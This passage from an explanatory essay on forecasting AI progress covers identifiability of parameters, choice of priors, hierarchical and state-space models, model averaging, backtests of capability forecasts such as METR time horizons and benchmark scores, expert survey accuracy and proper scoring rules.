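The forecaster has learned something about a, because its standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.71 in the first row. But the difference a − b has the same distribution as before. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) shows that a Bayesian analysis is always possible if the priors are proper, meaning that their probabilities add up to 1, but that some quantities, like a − b here, will have identical priors and posteriors. Flat priors that extend to infinity can fail. Here they would make every split of s equally probable, and since there is no limit to how large a and −b could be, those probabilities couldn't add up to 1.

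The split doesn't affect a forecast if both rates stay the same, because the count grows at rate s either way. But a reporting probability can't exceed 1, so its growth has to stop eventually. If the probability is 50% now and b is 0.3, it will reach 1 in 2.3 years, and growth in the count will then drop from 82% to 35% a year. If b is 0.54, as in the second row, growth will drop to 6% after 1.3 years.

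In some models, the data can narrow a parameter to an interval but never to a point. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) gives the example of a randomised trial in which some people always take the treatment and others never do, whatever the researchers assign them. No amount of data would show how the never-takers would respond to treatment. If these two groups make up 40% of the population, the treatment's average effect on the chance of a good outcome could lie anywhere in an interval 0.4 wide.

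Non-Bayesian analysts usually report only the interval, whereas a Bayesian posterior also makes some values within it more probable than others. To find out whether this helps, Gustafson drew 10,000 sets of true values from the prior and compared the posterior with a uniform distribution over the interval. The posterior density at the true value was typically about 12% higher in the trial example and 21% higher in a genetic one. The gains are modest and depend on drawing the true values from the analyst's own prior. An analyst with a poor prior could do worse than the uniform distribution.

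### Did the data or the prior narrow the range?

The usual way to check whether the data informed a parameter is to plot its prior and posterior together. If they coincide, the data added nothing, as with the singularity date in Moss's model of time horizons. But a posterior that differs from its prior doesn't prove that the data can determine the parameter. In the example above, the posterior for the harm rate's growth is narrower than the prior, even though the growth would remain uncertain with unlimited data.

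Inconsistent terminology can add to the confusion. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) calls a quantity identified if its prior and posterior differ at all. The parameter *a* is identified by that definition, even though it is structurally non-identifiable in the systems biologists' sense.

In *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011) demonstrated the problem with a small model of interest rates, output and inflation. They simulated 10,000 observations and estimated four parameters, each with a prior variance of 1. One of them, the discount factor, doesn't appear in the likelihood. The table compares it with the response of output to interest rates, which the data do determine.

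| Observations | Posterior variance, response of output | Posterior variance, discount factor, independent priors | Posterior variance, discount factor, correlated priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.516 | 0.298 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.432 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.411 | 0.128 |

In the last column, the prior correlation between the discount factor and the response of output is 0.9, so information about one is also information about the other. An analyst who compared only the discount factor's prior variance of 1 with its final variance of 0.128 would conclude that the data were highly informative about it. The variance falls even when the priors are independent, because the model has a unique stable solution only for some combinations of parameters.

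Koop and colleagues therefore recommend watching how quickly precision, which is one over the variance, improves as the sample grows. For an identified parameter it eventually rises in proportion to the number of observations. For an unidentified one it rises more slowly or levels off. An analyst can simulate ever longer records from the model, fit each of them and compare the results. Suppose each year of incident data measures s with a standard error of 1, and both priors have a standard deviation of 1. After T years, the precision of s is T + 1/2, but the precision of a is

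(2T + 1) / (T + 1),

which never exceeds 2. A precision of 2 is the standard deviation of 0.71 in the first table.

This check mainly detects structural failures. The ceiling of a logistic curve would pass it, because the estimate becomes more precise once the simulated record is long enough for growth to slow. A forecaster also needs to check how precise the estimate is when the simulated record is only as long as the real one.

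Varying the prior is a more direct test. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests making the prior ever wider and seeing whether the parameter becomes unidentified. If the data determine only the sum of a and b, and both have a prior standard deviation of A, the posterior standard deviation of a is 0.71 × A, so doubling the width of the prior doubles the width of the posterior. The test works less well for a parameter with natural limits, such as a reporting probability. If the data carry no information about it, a prior that peaks at 50% gives a posterior that peaks at 50%, which can easily be mistaken for an estimate based on the data.

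### Estimating the return to research from one observation

Erdil and colleagues made the most thorough use of these methods in AI forecasting, estimating the return to research, λ/β, for several kinds of software. They used Jones's growth equation with an added constant, θ, that sets the overall pace. Allowing for random variation adds a fourth unknown, σ, so conventional methods need at least four data points. For the chess engine Stockfish they had 255, and maximum likelihood gave a return of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. For four other areas they had only one figure each, the average growth in efficiency over a period of four to 21 years.

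To calculate a likelihood from one observation, they turned the equation into a random process:

dA/A = θA^(−β)I^λ dt + σA^(−β/2)I^(λ/2) dW,

where A is software efficiency, I is research effort and dW is a random shock. A known formula gives the probability of each possible final efficiency, given the initial efficiency and the research effort in between. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the area.

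They gave λ and β independent half-Cauchy priors, which are very wide distributions over positive numbers. Each has a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7. The implied prior for the return λ/β also has a median of 1, but its 90% range is wider, from 0.027 to 37.5. The table shows how one observation changed that range. The naive ratio is g_A/g_I, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort.

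| Area | Doubling time of efficiency | Naive ratio | Posterior median return | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

(SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan subject to a set of limits.)

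For computer vision, a single observation narrowed the range for the return from about 1,400-fold under the prior to threefold. The individual parameters remained much less certain, with ranges of 18-fold for β and 21-fold for λ. As with the sum of two growth rates, the observation mostly constrained one combination of parameters.

But the observation couldn't have narrowed the return without the prior. If θ could take any value, every return would fit a single growth figure perfectly, because θ could make up the difference. Erdil and colleagues chose the scale of the prior for θ so that efficiency would typically grow at the return multiplied by g_I. An observed growth rate of g_A then implies a return near g_A/g_I, so the posterior medians are unsurprisingly close to the naive ratios. They acknowledge that the choice of scale has a large effect. When progress is slower than that scale implies,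 the calculation tends to attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers the estimated return.

They still prefer the Bayesian method to the naive ratio, because the ratio relies on the same equation and has no measure of uncertainty. The ratio can also mislead, as it did for Stockfish, where growth of 55% a year in efficiency and 23% in testing effort gave a naive return of 2.4. The full model's estimate was 0.825, which is below 1, a common threshold in debates about whether software progress could accelerate by itself.

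Neither method protects against poor data. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance. For computer vision, research effort was measured by the number of authors, whose logarithm grew by about 0.64 a year. If a better measure that included computing power for experiments had grown by 1.0, the naive return would fall from 1.45 to 0.92.

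Erdil and colleagues warn that scarce data can't show whether the equation fits. If it is wrong, the posterior has little value, and its 90% interval understates the uncertainty. In their analysis of US productivity, which used 66 observations, they couldn't reject the possibility that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Their estimate of the return had a standard error of 17.4 when λ could be negative and 0.056 when they required λ to be positive. That requirement is sensible, since more research is unlikely to slow progress, but it accounts for nearly all of the apparent precision.

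### Later estimates and better priors

Later work has raised doubts about the estimates more than it has narrowed them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability is above 1, but the ranges include values below it, and the post describes the data on research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most measured software progress may come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help mainly at large scale.

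*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that these estimates may count as software progress some gains that depended on the growth of computing power. If a third of the measured gains in computer vision were of this kind, the naive return would fall from 1.45 to 0.97. The estimates also measure efficiency in training models, and the return could differ for efficiency in running them.

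A forecaster who can't get more data of the same kind can look for a better prior, for example from other technologies. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, takes a typical return of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' work, assumes that λ is 0.4, and sets its equivalent of β at 0.4/1.25 = 0.32, with about a tenfold range of uncertainty. This is reasonable, but the 1.25 depends on the earlier paper's assumptions, so two forecasts that both use it would provide little independent support for each other.

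Theory can rule out some values, such as a negative λ or a reporting probability above 1. Experiments can supply a prior for parameters that trends can't isolate, such as AI's effect on researchers' productivity. The evidence behind the prior has to be separate from the data in the likelihood. Erdil and colleagues advise against priors based on intuitions formed by seeing the data, because the forecaster would count the same evidence twice.

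Priors also commonly come from experts, as in the AI 2027 timeline models. The analyst asks for a range instead of a single number and fits a distribution to it. Suppose an expert on incident databases is 90% sure that the reporting probability has grown by 0% to 50% a year. A normal prior for b with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.12 matches that range. With s = 0.6 and the same wide prior for a as before, the estimated growth in the harm rate is 48% a year, with a 95% credible interval from 16% to 88%.

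This is much more useful than the earlier answers, but it depends heavily on the expert's judgment. If reporting had actually doubled every year, the harm rate would have fallen by about 9% a year, which is well outside the interval. An audit of how many known incidents reached the database could reveal the mistake, but more incident counts never would.

### Borrowing from related series

A hierarchical model estimates several related parameters together and lets the data influence how similar they are. If x_j is the estimate for group j, with standard error e_j, the simplest version is

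x_j = θ_j + error, where the error has standard deviation e_j

θ_j = μ + difference, where the difference has standard deviation τ.

Here θ_j is the group's true value, μ is the average over all groups and τ is the typical difference between them. The model pulls each estimate towards μ, and pulls the least precise ones most strongly. If τ is small, the groups are nearly alike and the model pools them almost completely, while a large τ leaves each group with roughly its own estimate.

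As an example, the next table applies the model to the logarithms of Erdil and colleagues' five estimates of the returns to software research, including the one for Stockfish, and predicts the return in a new area such as language models. The calculation is rough because four of the five estimates already reflect a prior.

| Assumed τ | Return for SAT solvers after pooling | Median for a new area | 90% range for a new area |
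|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 to 9.2 |

The five estimates are compatible with all three values of τ. With so few groups, the data barely determine how much the groups differ, so the range for a new area depends mainly on the prior for τ. A forecaster who set τ at 0.2 would get a narrow range for language models without using any data on them.

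The model also assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the forecaster has no reason beforehand to expect a higher value in one than in another. That is doubtful here, because developers can test a change to a chess engine cheaply, whereas a change to a large language model may need an expensive training run. If SAT solvers really do have a return of 3.5, pooling has made their estimate worse by pulling it towards the estimates for groups that work differently. The same could happen to language models, and it would be harder to notice because they have so little data.

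### Letting the growth rate drift

A state-space model separates the quantity a forecaster wants to know from the noisy measurements of it, and lets that quantity change over time. One common version, the local linear trend, has three equations:

y_t = L_t + e_t

L_(t+1) = L_t + g_t

g_(t+1) = g_t + v_t.

In year t, L is the logarithm of true capability, y is its measured value and e is the measurement error. The growth rate g changes each year by a random amount v with standard deviation σ_v. If σ_v is zero, growth never changes and the model is a straight line. If σ_v is large, the model discounts older data quickly, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a start date for the trend.

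The value of σ_v has an enormous effect on long forecasts. After h years, drift in the growth rate adds an error to the forecast with variance

σ_v² × [1² + 2² + … + (h − 1)²].

| σ_v (doublings a year) | 95% range from drift after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | factor of 1.8 either way | factor of 4.4 |
| 1.0 | factor of 21 | factor of 1,700 |

A short record contains little information about σ_v. Three years of data give three yearly growth rates and only two changes between them. Even if the forecaster measured both changes perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for σ_v would run from about half the estimate to six times it. The prior for σ_v therefore largely determines how uncertain the five-year forecast looks.

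The model also assumes that growth changes gradually and is as likely to rise as to fall. A sudden jump, such as the arrival of reasoning models may have caused, would look like several years of unusual growth unless the forecaster added a term for jumps. But according to *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023), expanding a Bayesian model tends to make its parameters harder to estimate and its predictions harder to prove wrong. The paper doesn't oppose expansion in general, but fitting the past record is weak evidence for a model flexible enough to fit any record.

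### Averaging over models

Instead of choosing between a curve with a ceiling and one without, a forecaster can average their predictions. In Bayesian model averaging, the weight of each model is proportional to

prior probability of the model × probability that the model gave to the data.

If two models fit almost equally well, the second factor is nearly the same for both, so the weights stay close to their prior values. The earlier logistic example, with a starting level of 1 and a ceiling of 640, shows how slowly the weights can move. The table compares that curve with the best-fitting exponential, again ignoring random scatter.

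| Length of record | Probability of the ceiling, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 50% |
| 4 years | 12% | 56% |
| 5 years | 60% | 93% |

Three years of data have hardly changed the weight either forecaster gives to each curve. The two curves reach 550 and 4,100 at six years. The weighted average of these levels is about 3,700 for the first forecaster and 2,300 for the second, and nearly all of the difference comes from their priors.

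In a full calculation, the weights also depend on the priors for the parameters within each model. Suppose the data determine an extra parameter fairly well. Making its prior ten times wider barely changes its estimate, but reduces the model's weight about tenfold, because the model spreads its predictions over many more possible data sets. A forecaster who chose the width casually could therefore change the weights substantially without noticing.

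Stacking avoids prior probabilities for the models. It chooses the weights w_k that give the best combined predictions of data left out of the fit, by maximising

Σᵢ ln [Σ_k w_k p_k(yᵢ)],

where p_k(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gives to observation i when that observation is left out. If all the models give each observation the same probability, this sum is the same for every set of weights. The weights are then unidentified themselves, and if the models differ only slightly, a few observations can determine them. Stacking is most useful when models make different predictions over the period a forecaster can test, which is exactly what the competing capability curves fail to do.

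Simpler methods can produce false confidence. The predictive scores of Moss's four curves differ by at most 6 points, which is negligible, but converting the scores directly into weights would give the best curve about 400 (e⁶) times the weight of the worst.

Averaging models can also hide disagreement between them. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, 2.58 and −0.10, average to 1.24 if each model gets half the weight, which is several standard errors from both estimates. Reporting both estimates with their weights would be much more informative. Averaging also provides no protection if all the models on the forecaster's list are wrong.

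### Does this present opinion as inference?

Critics of Bayesian methods have good reason to worry about weakly identified models. The economist Fabio Canova, quoted by Koop and colleagues, pointed out that an analyst can easily hide identification problems by choosing tight priors and presenting tidy posteriors. Moon and Schorfheide, in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found that even with very large samples a Bayesian credible set can lie strictly inside the range of values the data allow, while a confidence set extends slightly beyond it. The credible set therefore excludes some values only because the prior made them improbable, as the expert's prior did with a falling harm rate.

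The usual reply, which is largely right, is that every forecast needs assumptions of this sort and writing them as a prior at least makes them visible. A forecaster who treats growth in incident counts as growth in harm has assumed that the reporting probability never changes, which is equivalent to giving b a prior with a standard deviation of zero. Likewise, fitting an exponential gives zero probability to a ceiling. Both assumptions are stronger than any prior in the examples above, and they are easier to overlook because nobody has written them down as priors.

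Some non-Bayesian methods also include penalties that act as priors. Ho and colleagues fitted their benchmark model by least squares with a penalty on large parameter values, which has the same effect on the best estimate as a normal prior centred on zero. METR's mistaken penalty on steep success curves was of the same kind.

But readers can see the assumption in a prior only if the forecaster publishes the prior beside the posterior and shows how the answer changes under other reasonable priors. A posterior interval alone can hide as much as a fitted line does. Forecasters can also help readers by separating what the data determine from what the prior adds. In the incident example, a forecaster would report the 82% growth in counts per unit of exposure as a measurement, and the 48% growth in the harm rate as an estimate that depends on one expert's view of reporting.

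## Which simpler methods work on short records, and how can a forecast be tested?

A forecaster who doesn't want to defend a prior can use a simpler model. Simpler models react less to chance in the data, but they are usually biased, as a trend line is when it starts too early. Simplifying a model helps if it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias.

### Fixing, combining and penalising parameters

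The forecaster first finds out which combinations of parameters the data determine, for example by using profile likelihoods, and then rewrites the model in terms of those combinations. With incident counts, this means estimating a single growth rate for the product of the harm rate and the reporting probability.

Fixing a parameter doesn't limit which data a model can fit if it only sets the scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. This fixed the arbitrary zero point and unit of their capability scale without ruling out any pattern of scores.

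Fixing a parameter that shapes the forecast is riskier. In the earlier example of 25 systems released over three years, a straight line fixes the yearly change in the growth rate at zero, while a quadratic estimates it with a standard error of about 0.3 doublings. The line gives the better long-range forecast only if the true change is smaller than that standard error.

Penalised estimation is a compromise between the two. The forecaster keeps the extra parameter but minimises

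χ² + c²/τ²,

where c is the yearly change in the growth rate and τ sets how cheaply the fit can depart from zero. If s is the standard error of the ordinary estimate, the penalty multiplies that estimate by τ²/(τ² + s²). Setting τ equal to s halves it. The table shows the typical error of the trend three years after the record ends, in doublings.

| True yearly change in growth rate | Line | Penalised quadratic | Quadratic |
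|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The penalised fit is never far from the best of the three, and it avoids the largest errors, but the forecaster still has to choose τ. The usual method, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts data left out of the fit, works poorly here because the curves for different values of τ barely differ within the record. Choosing τ is therefore much like choosing the width of a prior.

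### Damped trends and averages

A damped trend assumes that growth will slow by a fixed proportion each year. If L is the latest level in doublings, g the current yearly growth and δ a damping factor between 0 and 1, the forecast h years ahead is

L + g(δ + δ² + … + δʰ).

With g at 3 and δ at 0.8, the forecast rises by 5.9 doublings in three years instead of 9, and never rises by more than 12. Damping also reduces the effect of errors in g. If g has a standard error of 0.34, the resulting error in the three-year forecast falls from 1.0 doublings to 0.7. But if growth doesn't slow at all, the damped forecast will be 3.1 doublings too low after three years, a factor of almost nine.

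Averaging several simple forecasts reduces error to the extent that their mistakes differ. If k unbiased forecasts have errors of equal variance v and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average is

v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k.

Averaging four forecasts with independent errors cuts the typical error in half. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only 8%. Forecasts that extrapolate the same capability record probably have similarly correlated errors. Using equal weights avoids having to estimate weights from a record too short to determine them, but the average keeps any bias that the forecasts share.

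### What the forecasting competitions found

Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run the best-known tests of such methods, the M competitions. The organisers hide the end of each series, competitors forecast it, and the organisers compare the errors. M3 compared 24 methods on 3,003 series, and Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the results in 2000. Complicated methods did not generally beat simple ones, and damped-trend methods did well. The most accurate entry was the Theta method, which Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed to be equivalent to a smoothed recent level plus half the slope of a fitted straight line.

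The M4 forecasting competition, in 2018, used 100,000 series and gave a more mixed result. The winner combined exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, with a neural network. It was nearly 10% more accurate than a plain average of three exponential-smoothing forecasts, one of which damped the trend. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat that average. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations.

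The method that won the M4 forecasting competition learned patterns from thousands of series at once. Nobody has thousands of AI capability records, so M4 gives little reason to fit a complicated model to a single record.

The case for damping applies less well to capability trends. Some yearly series in both competitions had only 13 or 14 observations before the hidden part, about as many as a capability trend. But they mostly came from business, economics and demography, where quantities tend to grow by a few per cent a year. Capability measures can grow several-fold in a year, their data points fall on irregular dates, and each point sets a new record. The competitions also measured average accuracy over thousands of series, and a method that wins on average can do badly on an unusual series.

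### Hiding the latest data

A forecaster can compare methods on a single record by backtesting them. The forecaster chooses a past date, fits each method only to data from before that date, forecasts what came next and scores the error, then moves the date forward and repeats.

Short records allow few such tests. Suppose a forecaster has three years of data, needs at least one year to fit a trend, and makes a one-year forecast every quarter. That gives five forecasts, but consecutive ones share three of their four quarters, so an unexpected breakthrough in a shared quarter affects both. If capability follows a random walk, the errors of consecutive forecasts have a correlation of about 0.75, and the five forecasts provide as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent ones. Making 13 monthly forecasts over the same period wouldn't provide more information.

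A backtest of this length can expose a terrible method but can't rank two reasonable ones.

Backtests can also make a method look more accurate than it is. The forecaster already knows roughly what happened, and may try several methods and report only the best. Later revisions can also add information that wasn't available at the time, if old scores depend on benchmarks that didn't yet exist. Forecasters can't always rebuild the original data. For example, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 systems when it moved to version 1.1, so a forecast made on the old scale may have to be scored on a new one.

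Software that forecasts world events can do much better in backtests than in live tests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims that this software matches the best human forecasters came from backtests on questions with known answers, and nobody has reliably reproduced them in live tests. Professional forecasters were still ahead in May 2026.

### Backtests of AI capability forecasts

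Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic backtest, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

Researchers compared six methods of predicting scores on six benchmarks. Two predicted a score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a benchmark score. This measure was either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, or the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best separates the models. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for leading models, in percentage points.

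| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The intermediate step helped when the method started from release dates. But each figure comes from at most three test periods and a few leading models, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

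Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores for January 2026, almost a year ahead. They predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high. That is a good result for a forecast that far ahead. It is a little surprising that the forecast was too high, since they had expected it to be too cautious because their method left out the gains from reasoning models.

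Some of their other forecasts are hard to test. On METR's RE-Bench, for example, they expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost any plausible outcome falls within that range.

Ho and colleagues backtested their capability scale from September 2024. A straight line fitted to the leading models up to then slightly underestimated progress over the following year, an error they attribute to reasoning models. They chose that date because it was close to the worst one for the method.

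Their published scores can be used to roughly estimate the size of such a miss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and they estimated that scores grew by 0.352 units a year before the apparent break that spring. At that rate, scores would have reached 2.21 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. This simple extrapolation would have put the arrival of a model as capable as GPT-5 about 15 months too late.

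In December 2025 they also made a genuine forecast, that growth of 0.55 units a year would continue and bring the leading score to about 4.4 by October 2028. The first part of this can be checked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of their measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit is about 24 points. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 166. The table starts from GPT-5's score of 150 and applies four growth rates.

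| Growth rate used | Units a year | Forecast for September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the full trend, as in the Theta method | 0.28 | 157 | 9 too low |
| Trend before April 2024 | 0.35 | 159 | 7 too low |
| Full trend | 0.55 | 164 | 2 too low |
| Trend after April 2024 | 0.69 | 168 | 2 too high |

The forecast by Ho and colleagues has held up well so far. But a trend that sped up in 2024 did equally well, so the extra year doesn't show which model is better. The conversion is also approximate, because Epoch has changed how it estimates the index. Heavy damping would have increased the error in both this test and the one from 2024, though two periods of fast growth can't show that it always would.

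Extrapolation has failed badly on at least one other measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes. This figure is uncertain because the model came close to the limit of what their task suite can measure, but even the low end of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

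### How well have expert panels done?

Forecasters can also ask people for their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May. The survey asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI system would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026.

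The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's average since 2019. At the faster pace of recent years, about one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The panel therefore seems to have followed the long-run trend or expected a slowdown.

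The question can't resolve before the end of December, but the median will probably be too low. Faisal relays a report that horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months. If that applies to 80% horizons, the longest would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. The resolution may also depend on which version of METR's data FRI uses, since *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours, already above all three medians.

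A difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours would mean little because horizon estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, with a 95% interval from 27 to 170 minutes. The panel was forecasting METR's published estimate, which includes that measurement error.

A longer-range forecast from the same survey looks more doubtful. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Starting from Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it took seven months to double.

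Experts have underestimated benchmark progress before. In an earlier FRI survey, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament also underestimated scores on three language-model benchmarks, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were further off than experts.

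Other forecasts have been more accurate, or have erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in a survey about progress during 2025 were about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, for which the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. But Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

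These results suggest that a panel should see the simple trend forecast before answering and explain any large departure from it, though they don't show that extrapolation is generally better than judgement.

### Telling skill from luck

To compare forecasters fairly, the organisers of a survey need a proper scoring rule, one under which people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The best known is the Brier score,

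(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q. The absolute error |p − o| is not proper. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect an absolute error of 0.42 from an honest answer and only 0.30 from answering 100%.

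For a quantity such as a time horizon, forecasters should give a whole probability distribution. A median of 3.4 hours alone doesn't show how unlikely the forecaster thought 14 hours was. The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to whole distributions by adding up the squared errors over every possible threshold.

Even a proper score needs many questions. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another is always 10 percentage points off. The second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by 0.01 on average. On questions with a true probability near 50%, the difference between their scores varies by about 0.1 from one question to the next. The average gap reaches 1.96 standard errors when

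0.01 = 1.96 × 0.1/√n,

so n is about 380 independent questions. Even then, a standard test would detect the difference only about half the time. If the second forecaster is 20 points off, 96 questions are enough for the same chance of detection.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that FRI's 2022 tournament had 169 participants but only 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. By the same calculation, 38 questions would give an even chance of detecting that a forecaster was about 32 points off. The tournament found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but it could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 20 points.

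The top of a leaderboard is especially hard to interpret because forecasters can get there by luck. If 100 people guess at random whether each of five benchmarks will end the year above the median forecast, about three will get all five right.

Forecasting errors on different questions about AI progress also tend to have the same causes. A single training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity within a few months, so a forecaster who didn't anticipate it would be wrong on all three. If a panel's AI questions provided the equivalent of ten independent questions a year, the panel would need almost ten years to reach the equivalent of 96.
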